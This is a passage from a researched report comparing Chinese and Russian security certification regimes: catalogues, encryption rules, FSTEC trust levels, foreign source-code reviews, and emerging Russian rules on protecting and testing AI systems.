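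The critics' strongest argument was against compulsory approval in the commercial market, and it lost much of its force when China narrowed the rule in April 2009. The United States had acknowledged in its WTO paper that other countries required testing for products used in sensitive government and national security applications. A Hong Kong lawyer quoted by Out-Law said the narrower Chinese rule was closer to common international practice. Governments could still disagree in good faith about how much of the Chinese state was sensitive enough to justify the requirement.

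There was also evidence of an economic motive. In 2008 the president of a state-sanctioned business group told Chinese state media that the rules would shield domestic suppliers from foreign rivals, which held 70 per cent of the market. McDonald reported this as a sign of protectionism, which it probably was, but a government that buys most of its security products from abroad may also have a security reason to want domestic suppliers. Since both motives favour the same rules, the rules alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

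Wineland also suggested that the two countries discuss the role of the Recognition Arrangement in the medium term. Liu answered with his point about international standards, and the cable records no further response. The leaked cable is the only source for this exchange.

### The catalogue under the Cybersecurity Law

China adopted its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. The current version, the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under what is now Article 25, as translated by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, vendors may sell critical network equipment and specialised security products only after a qualified body has certified the products or found that they meet the test requirements. The article applies to all sales in China, whether the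 buyer is a ministry or a private company.

A government catalogue determines which products are covered. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies published the first version in June 2017, listing four types of network equipment and eleven types of security product. The legal blog Inside Privacy reproduced the list. Comparing it with the product types named in the embassy cable shows how much of the 2007 plan had returned.

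| Type of product in 2007 | Entry in the 2017 catalogue | Main thresholds in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Hardware firewalls | 80 gigabits per second, 3 million simultaneous connections |
| Intrusion detection | Intrusion detection systems | 15 gigabits per second, 5 million simultaneous connections |
| Secure separation and information exchange | Security isolation products | 1 gigabit per second |
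| Security audit | Network auditing systems | 5 gigabits per second, 50,000 events recorded per second |
| Vulnerability scanners | Network vulnerability scanners | 60 addresses scanned at once |
| Anti-spam | Anti-spam products | More than 100 connections per second |
| Secure databases | Secure database systems | 4,500 transactions per second on a standard benchmark |
| Data backup and recovery | All-in-one backup machines | 20 terabytes |
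| Website recovery | Recovery products | Recovery within 2 milliseconds |
| Secure routers | Routers, as network equipment | 12 terabits per second, 550,000 routes |
| Secure operating systems | None | |
| Smart-card operating systems | None | |
| Separation cards and line selectors | None | |

Nine of the thirteen types reappeared in the catalogue as security products, and routers reappeared as network equipment. The thresholds limited the catalogue's effect at first. The one for firewalls was 80 gigabits per second, a capacity meant for large networks, and most offices use far smaller firewalls. The agencies described the catalogue as a first batch, and it has grown since. The EU SME Centre counts 34 types of security product alongside the original four types of equipment. It says a vendor can in most cases apply for this approval and the older 13-type certification at the same time.

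For several years the law prescribed no specific penalty for selling uncertified products. The 2025 amendment introduced penalties, which the law firm CMS lists among its main changes. Under Article 63 the authorities can now stop the sales and confiscate the proceeds. If the proceeds are 100,000 yuan or more, the authorities can also impose a fine of one to five times the proceeds. In serious cases they can revoke the company's business licence.

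Article 25 also requires the Cyberspace Administration to promote mutual recognition of certification and test results, so that products do not go through the same checks twice. The article does not mention foreign certificates and is probably meant to make Chinese agencies accept one another's results.

### Graded protection and foreign products

The catalogue regulates what vendors may sell, while the Multi-Level Protection Scheme regulates how organisations secure their networks and affects which products they buy. Organisations grade their networks from 1 to 5 according to the harm that a failure could do to national security, social order, the public interest or individuals. The police ministry runs the scheme, which it expanded in December 2019. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda, describe it in *Cybersecurity 2026* as China's main framework for cybersecurity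 certification and note that a government notice developed it further in 2025.

Article 23 of the amended law makes the scheme binding on all network operators. They must appoint someone responsible for security, protect their networks against viruses and intrusions, keep logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. These are ordinary precautions, and nothing in the article concerns the nationality of a supplier.

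According to foreign critics, the restrictions on suppliers apply at the higher grades. The Brussels think tank ECIPE, in an entry dated 2007, reports that the scheme prohibited government bodies from buying foreign products for systems classified as critical infrastructure. In 2025, TIA describes a softer rule, under which networks above level 3 must use products that are more "secure". TIA complains that nobody has explained how the authorities will judge this, and fears they will favour Chinese suppliers. Both organisations campaign for open trade, and one of them may have overstated the rule, or it may have changed in the eighteen years between the two descriptions. Under either version, a foreign vendor has little to gain from an international certificate, because Chinese officials would either exclude its product outright or decide for themselves what evidence of security to accept.

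### Certification of commercial encryption

China has restricted foreign suppliers most openly in encryption. In 1999 the State Council issued rules controlling its research, production, sale and use. In 2009 the European Communities complained in their WTO paper that only approved Chinese companies could make or distribute products whose core function was encryption. Foreign-owned companies established in China could not obtain the licence either, and the government and state-owned companies could buy only certified encryption products.

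Under such rules, whether a foreign vendor could apply depended on how the regulator classified its product. Qiang's assurance about foreign algorithms concerned products such as databases and routers, in which encryption is one function among many. If the regulator considered encryption a product's core function, the foreign vendor could not apply. ECIPE reports that in 2007 the regulator began treating smart cards and the security chips in computers as core encryption products, after which foreign companies could no longer make or sell them in China.

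The Cryptography Law replaced this approach, at least in part, from January 2020. It requires a security assessment for commercial encryption that involves national security, the economy or the public interest. Japan and the EU challenged it in the WTO committee in November 2019, according to the Taiwanese trade law bulletin 經貿法訊 (2021). The regulator has since built up a certification system for commercial encryption. The EU SME Centre says the system covers products with encryption functions even if encryption is not their main purpose. This can affect a very wide range of software and equipment.

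TIA complains that rules from April 2023 do not support the encryption algorithms that international standards specify, and that they extend requirements meant for critical infrastructure, the party and the government to other networks above level 3 of the protection scheme. The European industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued during the drafting that WTO rules oblige China to use international standards, but acknowledged that a member may depart from those standards where they are unsuitable for a legitimate aim such as national security. China can invoke that exception for almost any use of encryption, and another government would struggle to prove that the security concern is not genuine.

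Newer rules on commercial cryptography in critical infrastructure took effect on 1 August 2025. The State Cryptography Administration, the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry issued them jointly and share responsibility for supervision. The regulators for each industry must report to all three by the end of March every year. In 2024, Japan's trade ministry, METI, still listed Chinese encryption rules among its trade complaints, along with the Cybersecurity Law and a security standard for office equipment. That standard was only recommended, but it was already among the earlier complaints on the WTO (2024) committee's list that March.

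### National security review and the Micron decision

A product that has passed every required test can still fail a separate national security review. Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to submit a purchase for this review if it may affect national security. Critical infrastructure includes communications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and electronic government, along with anything else whose failure would cause serious public harm.

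Besides technical flaws, reviewers must consider whether political, diplomatic or trade factors could interrupt the supply, according to TIA's account of the review rules. TIA expects this to count mainly against American products, because their makers have to obey US export controls. The criterion has some basis, since a power company that depends on a supplier's security updates has a problem if a foreign government can stop them. But a Common Criteria evaluation, at any level, would not assess that risk.

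The American memory chip maker Micron is the best-known case. It reportedly failed a review in 2023, with consequences for critical infrastructure operators, according to the law firm Linklaters in *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*. Under Article 67, an operator that uses a product without approval must stop and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The managers responsible also face personal fines. Since the 2025 amendment, the operator must also remove any effects on national security. If memory chips are already installed in thousands of servers, this could cost far more than the fine, depending on how the authorities interpret the requirement.

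### CNITSEC's lists of "secure and reliable" products

On 26 December 2023, CNITSEC published a list of processors, operating systems and database systems that it considered secure and reliable enough for businesses, Digitimes reported. None of its 18 processors came from Intel or AMD, according to TechRadar's *Chinese government blocks use of Intel, AMD chips in hardware*. TechRadar described the American chips as removed from the list, but CNITSEC had numbered the document as its first of 2023, so there may have been no earlier list to remove them from.

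The operating systems were all Chinese. The processors closest to being foreign came from Zhaoxin, a Shanghai company in which Taiwan's Via Technologies has a minority stake. DevStyleR, citing The Register, reported that Zhaoxin is licensed to make chips with the x86 architecture, which Intel and AMD use. These chips were weaker than Intel's and AMD's server processors but could run some desktop computers.

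The list names only products that passed, so Intel may have applied and failed or never applied. CNITSEC's graded evaluation is based on a published international standard, so a vendor can work out in advance what an EAL4 evaluation will involve. "Secure and reliable" is closer to phrases such as "secure and controllable", which TIA says Chinese agencies use in their purchasing guidelines without clearly defining them. TIA also reports informal guidance to government bodies and state-owned companies to avoid American equipment. If so, an American vendor on the list might still have struggled to sell to them.

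In May 2026 China added AI chips to the official list for the first time, according to ABS News Service's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026). *Nine Domestic AI Chips Earn Top‑Tier Security Certification*, from the trade site Architects' Tech Alliance, lists nine chips, all Chinese, including two each from Huawei and Alibaba. It names CNITSEC as one of the two bodies that issued the certificates, and claims that government, finance, telecommunications and energy companies must now buy certified AI chips. Neither site is a strong source, and the claim about compulsory purchasing in particular needs official confirmation.

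### The reported instruction of January 2026

In January 2026, Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. Reuters relied on two people briefed on the matter and could not establish how many companies had received the notice. Bloomberg's *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026) described a government directive that Bloomberg had seen. The directive named Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and more than ten others, and gave companies until mid-2026 to replace their products with Chinese ones.

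The directive warned that the products could send sensitive data abroad and accused the firms of having ties to intelligence agencies. It gave no evidence for the accusation and did not explain what was wrong with the products. A related notice from a securities regulator, dated 19 December 2025, said that "recent work" had found security problems in Palo Alto's products, but it also gave no details. Whoever compiled the list of firms may not have looked closely at the Chinese market, since Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty told Bloomberg that they sold nothing there.

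Fortinet's firewalls have held Canadian certificates at EAL4+, and any that met the catalogue's thresholds would also have needed Chinese approval before going on sale in China. Neither certificate could have refuted the accusation in the directive, because an evaluator can search a particular version of a firewall for hidden functions but cannot rule out that an intelligence agency will later ask the manufacturer for help. The United States has restricted some Chinese suppliers on similar grounds.

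## Russia's FSTEC certification

Russian ministries, banks and power companies often have to buy security products certified by the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). According to a profile on CNews, a Russian technology news site, FSTEC also develops policy on protecting information and licenses work that involves state secrets. Unlike CNITSEC in China, it leaves testing to outside laboratories, and separate certification bodies review the results. The Russian scheme resembles those of the Recognition Arrangement's members in this respect, but it has long included a search for hidden functions and uses its own grades, requiring source code starting at a fairly low grade.

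The certificate has commercial value. After the Russian security company Positive Technologies obtained one for its antivirus software in 2026, it announced that it could sell the software to state companies, banks, operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies получила сертификат ФСТЭК на средства антивирусной защиты* (2026). Some of these customers could not have bought the software without the certificate.

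### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Russia built up its rules over about twenty years and kept the older ones in use alongside the new. Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, three managers of the Moscow testing laboratory NPO Echelon, described the process in *Russian IT Security Certification Scheme* (2014), which they presented at an international Common Criteria conference in New Delhi.

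Russia's first evaluation criteria appeared in a 1992 document on preventing unauthorised access to information, which covers areas such as passwords and access rights. It follows the approach of the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for grading computer systems. The grades ran from D, for systems that did not qualify for a higher grade, to A1, for systems with a formally verified design. Each grade prescribed the security functions a system must have and the evidence required for them, whereas under the Common Criteria vendors can write their own claims.

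A government decree of June 1995 established the certification system. Rules for firewalls followed in 1997, and rules on searching for undeclared capabilities in 1999. If a product was neither a firewall nor an access control system, the laboratory tested it against a specification that the developer had written. The certificate then showed only that the product met that specification, which could require little.

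In 2002 the Russian authorities approved translations of the Common Criteria and its evaluation method, and Russia later adopted national standards corresponding to ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045. These changes made little difference to most products until 2012, when FSTEC began to introduce the approach systematically, one type of product at a time, starting with intrusion detection systems and antivirus software. For each type, FSTEC issues a regulation that defines several protection classes, and it approves a protection profile for each class. Developers base their security targets on these profiles.

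Barabanov and colleagues explain that FSTEC wanted repeatable test results and certificates that people would trust more. Russia could pursue both goals without accepting other countries' certificates.

### The search for undeclared capabilities

Undeclared capabilities are functions that a product has but its documentation does not describe, such as a test account that a programmer forgot to remove or a deliberately hidden back door. The 1999 rules provide for two kinds of source code analysis to find them. In static analysis, the laboratory examines the code without running it, and in dynamic analysis, it runs the program and observes what it does.

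The search starts from the code, not the vendor's claims, so a laboratory that does it properly should find a remote administration console even if the vendor left it out of the security target. This approach suits a state that buys software from countries it does not trust. In the Russian journal article *Об оценке соответствия средств защиты информации сообразно «Общим критериям»*, Barabanov and colleagues (2015) suggest that dependence on foreign technology is probably why the state attaches such importance to certification.

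The search may have achieved little in its early years. A capable attacker would disguise a back door as a programming mistake, and the older rules did not require laboratories to look for mistakes. According to the 2014 paper, only enthusiasts looked for them. A laboratory could account for every function in a firewall and still miss a faulty password check that let anyone in.

Laboratories also often lacked the source code. The 2015 article compares certifications from 2011 to 2013 and finds that Russia lagged behind the Common Criteria schemes in access to code, which it calls a cause for concern. This is surprising because the Russian scheme has special rules on code analysis. The article says access should improve as large foreign developers open their code to Russian laboratories.

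The profiles introduced from 2012 onward made vulnerability analysis compulsory in every protection class. FSTEC's current rules combine this analysis with the search for undeclared capabilities in a single set of tests.

### Six trust levels

FSTEC introduced a new set of grades, called trust levels, in an order of July 2018, and replaced them from January 2021 with those in its Order No. 76 (2020). There are six levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the Common Criteria, with level 1 the highest. The public text is an extract that sets out the requirements for levels 6, 5 and 4. The three higher levels are presumably for products that protect state secrets.

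| | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State information systems | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Significant critical infrastructure | Category 3 | Category 2 | Category 1 |
| Systems with personal data | Protection levels 3 and 4 | Protection level 2 | Protection level 1 |
| What the developer documents | Functions, interfaces, subsystems and modules | Also source code and hardware diagrams | Also hardware description code and a formal security model |
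| What the functional tests must cover | Interfaces of the security functions | Also subsystems | Also modules that carry out security functions |
| Analysis of covert channels | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for telling customers how to limit a flaw | None | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Deadline for fixing or neutralising a flaw | None | 60 days | 60 days |

Class 1, category 1 and protection level 1 are the most demanding in their rows. Industrial control systems follow the same pattern as state information systems.

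The source code requirement is broader than EAL4's, which covers only the security functions. From trust level 5, the developer must provide the source code of all the software in the product, with checksums for the files. The only exception is for third-party components that neither implement nor affect the security functions. A firewall maker must therefore submit its own code even for the menus and help pages, which makes sense if the laboratory is looking for hidden functions anywhere in the product.

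Developers often know little about third-party components. They must then build in measures to block attacks through them, and they may reverse engineer the components to reconstruct the missing information.

Level 4 goes further in two respects. If the product controls access or filters traffic, the developer must describe the policy in a formal model and prove mathematically that its security conditions hold. The Common Criteria first require a formal model at EAL6. The developer and the laboratory must also look for covert channels, which are ways of leaking protected information through unmonitored parts of memory, and estimate how much information they could carry. Level 4 is still not equivalent to EAL6, because the two scales differ on many other points.

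Order No. 76 also sets a requirement for a product's origin. Since January 2022, the hardware of a level 5 or level 4 product must be listed in the state register of Russian electronic products. From January 2028, a level 4 product's processors, memory, network cards and graphics adapters must be listed too. FSTEC could defend this rule on the grounds that foreign chips may contain hidden functions that a laboratory is unlikely to find. But the rule would make it difficult for Russia to sign the Recognition Arrangement's declaration against laws that favour domestic products.

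### Trust levels and assurance levels side by side

Within FSTEC's scheme, trust levels have largely replaced the evaluation assurance levels (EALs). In 2014, a product in protection class 4, the most popular class, had to reach EAL3. Under Order No. 76, a class 4 product must reach trust level 4. The order has no table for converting between the two scales, although much of its content is familiar from the Common Criteria, such as the functional specification and the division of the design into subsystems and modules.

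Vendors now advertise the trust level. On 10 February 2026, the software company Flant received certificate No. 5038 for Deckhouse Stronghold, a program that stores passwords and keys. According to CNews' *Решение Deckhouse Stronghold получило сертификат ФСТЭК России* (2026), the certificate confirms trust level 4 and compliance with the product's technical specification. Certification therefore still includes the older practice of testing against a specification, but the trust level now adds a minimum that the developer cannot lower.

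The assurance levels remain in use elsewhere. In 2021 the Bank of Russia published a protection profile for the software of banks and other financial companies, which requires EAL4 with several additions. Two of these normally belong to EAL6: a complete mapping between the code and the design, and a vulnerability analysis that considers a highly capable attacker. The central bank has since announced a new edition of the profile.

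FSTEC's trust levels are easy to confuse with the levels of the international standard. tech-in-japan's *Review of changes in the 17th order of the FSTEC*, a blog post, reports that FSTEC issued a notice on the trust levels and warns readers not to confuse the two, but it gives the international standard's highest level as 5 instead of 7.

### A firewall from application to update

In July 2026, the CoreBit.NGFW firewall received FSTEC certificate No. 5077 under the requirements for multifunction firewalls. In November, Ideco NGFW received a certificate in the highest class for such products, according to CNews' *Ideco NGFW получил сертификат ФСТЭК по высшему классу защиты* (2026). The certification process depends on the class and the trust level. The example below is a firewall appliance whose maker needs trust level 4 to supply class 1 state information systems.

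The maker applies for certification and pays for it. It writes a specification that lists every function of the firewall, including those unrelated to security, and describes the subsystems and modules that implement them. It also provides the source code, a formal model of the filtering rules, and guides for users and administrators. An accompanying document lists the checksums of the installation files and programs so that customers can confirm that the installed version is the certified one.

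The maker then tests the firewall, and an accredited laboratory runs the same kinds of tests for the certification. The laboratory checks the security functions, searches for vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities, and analyses covert channels. It also compares the hardware with the diagrams and examines potentially dangerous components. A certification body reviews the laboratory's results under FSTEC's supervision, and FSTEC issues the certificate. The scheme also has a procedure for inspecting how the maker produces certified products.

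According to Echelon's breakdown of its own costs from the early years of the new profiles, studying the design documents took the most work, followed by functional testing and checks on the product's life cycle, while penetration testing took the least.

A certificate may cover a single batch of devices or a whole production series. Batch certification suits a one-off purchase but does not oblige anyone to maintain the product for long. Rules introduced from 2012 require applicants to maintain certified software throughout its life, so Barabanov and colleagues expected series certification to replace batch certification.

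After certification, the maker must watch public sources for flaws in the firewall and its third-party components, and test for further flaws itself. When it finds one, it has 48 hours to develop a temporary protection and send it to every customer, and 60 days to fix or neutralise the problem. It must test the changed version for new flaws and digitally sign the update. If it plans to stop supporting the firewall, it must tell customers and FSTEC at least a year in advance.

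These deadlines address a common problem with certification. An update that fixes a vulnerability also changes the program that the laboratory examined, so a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer, uncertified one. The newer Russian profiles let developers update a product between certifications if they can show that the change does not affect the certified functions.

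The maker must also report flaws to FSTEC, which runs a public database of threats and vulnerabilities. Like CNITSEC, FSTEC therefore both certifies products and collects information about vulnerabilities. The order also requires the maker to inform customers, so FSTEC would gain little by keeping a report secret unless it received the report well before customers were warned.

### The scheme in figures

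In 2014, Barabanov and colleagues counted 40 accredited laboratories and 9 certification bodies, some commercial and some government-owned. Firewalls were certified most often, whereas smart-card software led the international list. According to the 2015 article, Russia issued at least as many certificates as the international Common Criteria system. This comparison somewhat overstates Russia's relative output because its total includes certificates for single batches and even individual devices.

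Echelon found vulnerabilities in half of the products it tested under the new rules, Russian and foreign alike, and the developers fixed all of them. The paper does not specify how many products were tested or how serious the flaws were, so it is unclear how much weight the figure deserves. It is still reasonable evidence that the older procedure, which did not require a search for vulnerabilities, had been letting flawed products through.

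Echelon also earns money from the scheme as an accredited laboratory, and its customers in 2014 included IBM, Microsoft, SAP, Symantec and Huawei. A high rate of discovered flaws makes compulsory testing look worthwhile. Echelon's managers predicted that testing would become more expensive and that many laboratories would fail to meet the new requirements, which would have left more work for those that could. No independent source confirms the 50 per cent figure, although Echelon's commercial interest does not make its figures false.

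Certificate numbers give a rough idea of the scheme's recent activity. By late September 2026 FSTEC had issued certificate No. 5111, for an authentication product from the company Aladdin, according to CNews' *Получен сертификат ФСТЭК России на средство многофакторной аутентификации MFA JaCarta-3* (2026). If FSTEC numbers its certificates in order, it issued 73 after Flant's in February, or about ten a month. Fewer than 5,111 certificates are still valid, because the numbering includes old ones.

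### Encryption and the FSB

FSTEC's certification does not cover encryption. According to slides from the Russian information security firm ЦИБИТ (2025), FSTEC is responsible for non-cryptographic protection, such as access control and intrusion detection, while the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security service, is responsible for cryptographic protection.

A firewall that also encrypts traffic between two offices is therefore likely to involve both agencies. Flant's password store, for example, supports the Russian ciphers Kuznyechik and Magma. After obtaining the FSTEC certificate, Flant still planned a separate assessment of how the store affects the cryptographic component the company wants to build into it.

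The FSB has certified version 8 of Zastava, a line of products that protects network connections. According to CNews' *«Солар» представил сертифицированную ФСБ «Заставу» версии 8 с централизованным управлением на веб-технологии* (2026), the products combine Russian cryptographic standards with IPsec, the international standard for encrypted connections. Their vendor, the Russian company Solar, presents the certificate as proof that operators of state systems and critical infrastructure can use them without further changes.

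The FSB's Order No. 524 (2022) dealt with encryption in state information systems. In March 2025 the FSB approved new requirements that also apply to the systems of state enterprises and institutions, according to www1.ru's *Russian Government Services Obligated to Report Cyber Incidents to FSB* (2025). The article also describes a bill that would require government agencies to notify the FSB promptly of security incidents and send it the results of their internal investigations.

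The conflict of interest is sharper in the FSB's part of the scheme than in FSTEC's. ЦИБИТ's slides list closer control of digital communications, such as intercepting chats, among the FSB's current priorities. The FSB thus has an interest in reading encrypted messages while also deciding which encryption is good enough for the Russian state. The Canadian and Spanish certification bodies have a similar conflict, but few members of the Recognition Arrangement would trust the FSB as they trust Canada and Spain.

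### Certified developers

Since 2025 FSTEC has certified companies' software development processes as well as their products. It assesses these processes against GOST R 56939-2024, a national standard on secure development that took effect on 20 December 2024. The standard covers a product's whole life, from planning to support, and the work typically includes automated code analysis, threat modelling and vulnerability management.

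RusBITech-Astra, which develops the Astra Linux operating system, received certificate No. 3 in January 2025. FSTEC reissued the certificate in February 2026 to confirm compliance with the new edition of the standard. According to CNews' *Разработчик Astra Linux подтвердил соответствие процессов разработки ПО новым требованиям ФСТЭК России* (2026), the company may now analyse and test changes to its certified products without an outside laboratory, so it can prepare updates considerably faster.

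Few companies had this status in 2025. CNews reports that the security company InfoTeCS obtained certificate No. 4 in April of that year and that the developer of the Aurora mobile operating system received No. 6. These certificates are numbered separately from the product certificates.

An outside laboratory may take weeks to approve an urgent fix, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Customers of a certified developer can get the fix sooner, but nobody outside the company has checked that it introduces no new problems. FSTEC relies instead on its earlier examination of the company's working methods. Britain had similar doubts about examining individual products when it stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates, but Russia still certifies products.

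A foreign government that wanted to recognise a Russian certificate would now also have to trust the developer's own tests, because the laboratory might have examined a version of Astra Linux that customers replaced several updates ago.

### State information systems and AI since March 2026

FSTEC's Order No. 117 of April 2025 took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced the 2013 rules for state information systems, according to ibtrans.ru (2026). (The FSB's encryption order of March 2025 is also No. 117.) FSTEC's order also applies to other systems of government bodies, state enterprises and state institutions. The journal article *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период* (2026) describes a shift from designing a system's protection once to managing it continuously. According to the article, such detailed requirements mean more work and more human error.

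Order No. 76 refers to the repealed 2013 rules when it assigns trust levels to classes of state systems. But the levels evidently remain in use, because vendors have continued to obtain certificates at trust level 4. UserGate, for example, announced one in July 2026 for its security event monitoring system.

The new rules also cover artificial intelligence. In his conference slides *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ* (2026), the Russian professor Vladimir Los writes that organisations must protect information when they use AI, and may use "trusted" AI technologies to monitor their security. He points out that no official register of trusted AI technologies exists.

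Anton Basharin's slides, *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (2026), summarise two clauses of the order. Clause 60 covers the protection of data, models, parameters and processes, and clause 61 covers statistical criteria for unreliable answers and how to respond to them. A model's parameters include its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. On this summary, a Russian ministry that runs its own model already has a duty to protect the weights. But the order regulates state organisations and their systems, so it would not normally apply to a private laboratory that trains a model for the open market.

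FSTEC first added AI risks to its threat database in December 2025, according to www1.ru (2025). The entries list machine learning models and training data as possible targets, and describe attacks such as altering a model's standing instructions. In July 2026 FSTEC updated its requirements for protecting personal data, which CNews reported would cover the use of AI.

Russia has not yet decided how to certify AI systems. Los considers certification inevitable but is unsure whether it will be voluntary. One of the methods he presents treats a language model as a black box. The tester asks the model *M* reference questions and calculates the share *p* of correct answers. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*). With 90 correct answers out of 100, the margin is about 5.9 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 84.1 and 95.9 per cent.

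Los acknowledges practical difficulties, such as deciding automatically whether two answers mean the same thing and keeping the questions up to date. The method might help with the criteria in clause 61, but it provides no evidence about clause 60, because a model can answer 95 of 100 questions correctly while its weights are stored on a badly protected server.

Basharin's proposed test method draws on FSTEC's documents, the AI risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, and guides from OWASP, an international group of software security specialists. Russian specialists are still borrowing foreign criteria, as they did with the Orange Book in 1992.

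### The purposes of a national scheme

Order No. 76 applies to products that protect state secrets, other restricted information and significant critical infrastructure. It contains no criticism of foreign evaluations, and neither do CNITSEC's accounts of its own purpose.

In a 2015 article, Barabanov and colleagues expected that sharing the international standard would make it easier to bring advanced foreign products into Russia. McAfee and Trend Micro were the first companies to obtain certificates under the new Russian profiles, because they had already prepared much of the paperwork for Common Criteria evaluations elsewhere. They could reuse those documents but still needed a Russian evaluation.

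Both papers compare Russian certification with the international system in some detail, but neither discusses whether Russia should join the Recognition Arrangement. This omission is weak evidence of official policy, since the authors run a laboratory, Echelon. They also had no commercial reason to promote membership, because Echelon would lose work if Russia accepted foreign certificates without a new evaluation.

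Membership in the arrangement would have been of limited use to Russian buyers in 2014. Outside the collaborative profiles, the arrangement recognised certificates only up to EAL2, while Russia's most popular protection class required EAL3. The American scheme had begun replacing the assurance levels with simpler profiles based on EAL2, because evaluators could not reliably reproduce results at EAL3 or EAL4. Russia instead adopted stricter trust levels, which require source code for class 2 state systems. FSTEC would have had to lower its requirements to accept most recognised certificates as sufficient for those systems.

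## Foreign products in the Russian scheme, from source code inspection to suspension

A Western company that wanted to sell security products to the Russian state needed a Russian evaluation, even if the products were already certified elsewhere. Many companies accepted this, and a growing number let Russian laboratories inspect their source code.

### Who opened their code, and on what terms

In an undated Russian announcement, IBM reported that FSTEC had certified WebSphere MQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. IBM expected the certificate to encourage government organisations to use its WebSphere products more widely. The Information Security Center, a company based outside Moscow, carried out the tests. It has also reviewed IBM source code for FSTEC.

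In June 2017, Fortune published a Reuters investigation of these reviews, *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets*. According to FSTEC's published records, the agency reviewed source code for 13 products from Western companies between 1996 and 2013, less than one a year, and for 28 in the three years before the article, about nine a year.

Reuters' sources, including eight current and former American officials, linked the increase to the collapse in relations after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Another likely cause is that FSTEC's profiles had required vulnerability analysis since 2012, which is much easier with the source code. Barabanov and colleagues, whose statistics cover 2011 to 2013, noted in 2014 that more and more leading foreign developers were giving Russian laboratories access to their source code. The trend therefore probably began before the annexation,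 although politics may well have accelerated it.

The FSB asked for source code too. American trade lawyers and officials told Reuters that if a company refused, the FSB could deny approval or delay it indefinitely. The company could then lose sales in a market for information technology that the research firm IDC expected to be worth $18.4 billion in Russia in 2017.

The companies tried to limit the risk by controlling where reviewers saw the code. The entry for Cisco describes its general practice with regulators, because the company declined to discuss Russia.

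| Company | Place of review | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | An HPE research centre outside Russia | Close supervision; no code leaves the premises |
| McAfee | Company premises in the United States | Certified laboratories carry out the review |
| SAP | A secure SAP facility in Germany | Reviewers may also test the code |
| IBM | Secure facilities under IBM's control | "Strict procedures", which IBM did not describe |
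| Cisco | Independent laboratories that Cisco trusts | Small parts of the code only; Cisco checks them for exploitable flaws beforehand |

These terms make copying difficult, but a reviewer who notices a flaw in a firewall's password check can still remember it. Cisco's preliminary check deals with this only for flaws that Cisco can find.

The terms also limit what Russia learns. Reviewers look for back doors that a foreign intelligence service may have placed in the product, but a vendor that chooses which parts to show could leave out the part that contains one. FSTEC's current source code requirements make such omissions harder.

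### Symantec's refusal

Symantec, an American maker of security software, stopped cooperating in 2016 because it would no longer use outside testing laboratories that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their revenue from tests that governments require. Echelon, the Moscow laboratory whose managers wrote the 2014 paper, was one of those it excluded.

Echelon's chief executive, Alexey Markov, told Reuters that the company was private and independent, though it did business with the Russian military and law enforcement. Its website displayed medals from the Ministry of Defence and sometimes listed him as head of a ministry attestation centre. Markov said the title reflected only Echelon's role as an outside tester and the medals were insignificant. The Information Security Center's origins were closer to the ministry, since its founders set it up under the auspices of a ministry institute.

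Symantec did not claim that anyone had abused its code, and said it did not believe Russia had tried to hack into its products. It could no longer get approval for some of its business products in Russia, and did little business there as a result. Refusing was easier for Symantec, which was willing to give up the market, than it would have been for SAP or IBM, which had large Russian customers to keep.

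Symantec's second criterion would also exclude many laboratories outside Russia, because laboratories that depend on Common Criteria evaluations for their income are paid for tests that governments require, at least of their own suppliers. The first criterion, ties to a foreign state, is closer to the real concern, but it depends on which state the vendor considers foreign.

### The ArcSight review

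In October 2017 Reuters reported that HP Enterprise (HPE) had let Russia examine ArcSight, its cyberdefense software (Fortune, *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon*, 2017). ArcSight gathers activity records from servers, firewalls and individual computers, searches them for suspicious patterns such as many failed logins within seconds, and alerts analysts. The US Army, Air Force and Navy used it, and it helped guard SIPRNet, the network the Pentagon uses to exchange classified information.

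Echelon reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC in 2016. An HPE spokeswoman confirmed that the review was part of HPE's effort to sell the product to the Russian public sector. Russian tender records show that ArcSight's users included VTB Bank and the state media group Rossiya Segodnya.

Former American intelligence officials, former ArcSight employees and independent experts feared that the review could reveal weaknesses in ArcSight. An attacker who knew of one might stop the software from detecting an intrusion, leaving the military's analysts unaware of it. Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, pointed out that the attacker would first have to get past firewalls and other defences.

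Nobody Reuters interviewed for either article knew of any hacking or espionage that a source code review had made possible. This is some evidence against the worst fears about these reviews, since the sources included people who had worked in intelligence and would have had reason to mention such a case. But investigators who discover an attack can rarely tell whether the attacker learned of the flaw from a code review or by testing the finished product.

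HPE said the reviewers found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and declined to give details. HPE's statement addresses the Russian concern about hidden American spy tools, but not the American concern about ordinary mistakes. Echelon reported finding vulnerabilities in half of the products it tested, so if ArcSight was typical, there was about an even chance that Echelon found one there too.

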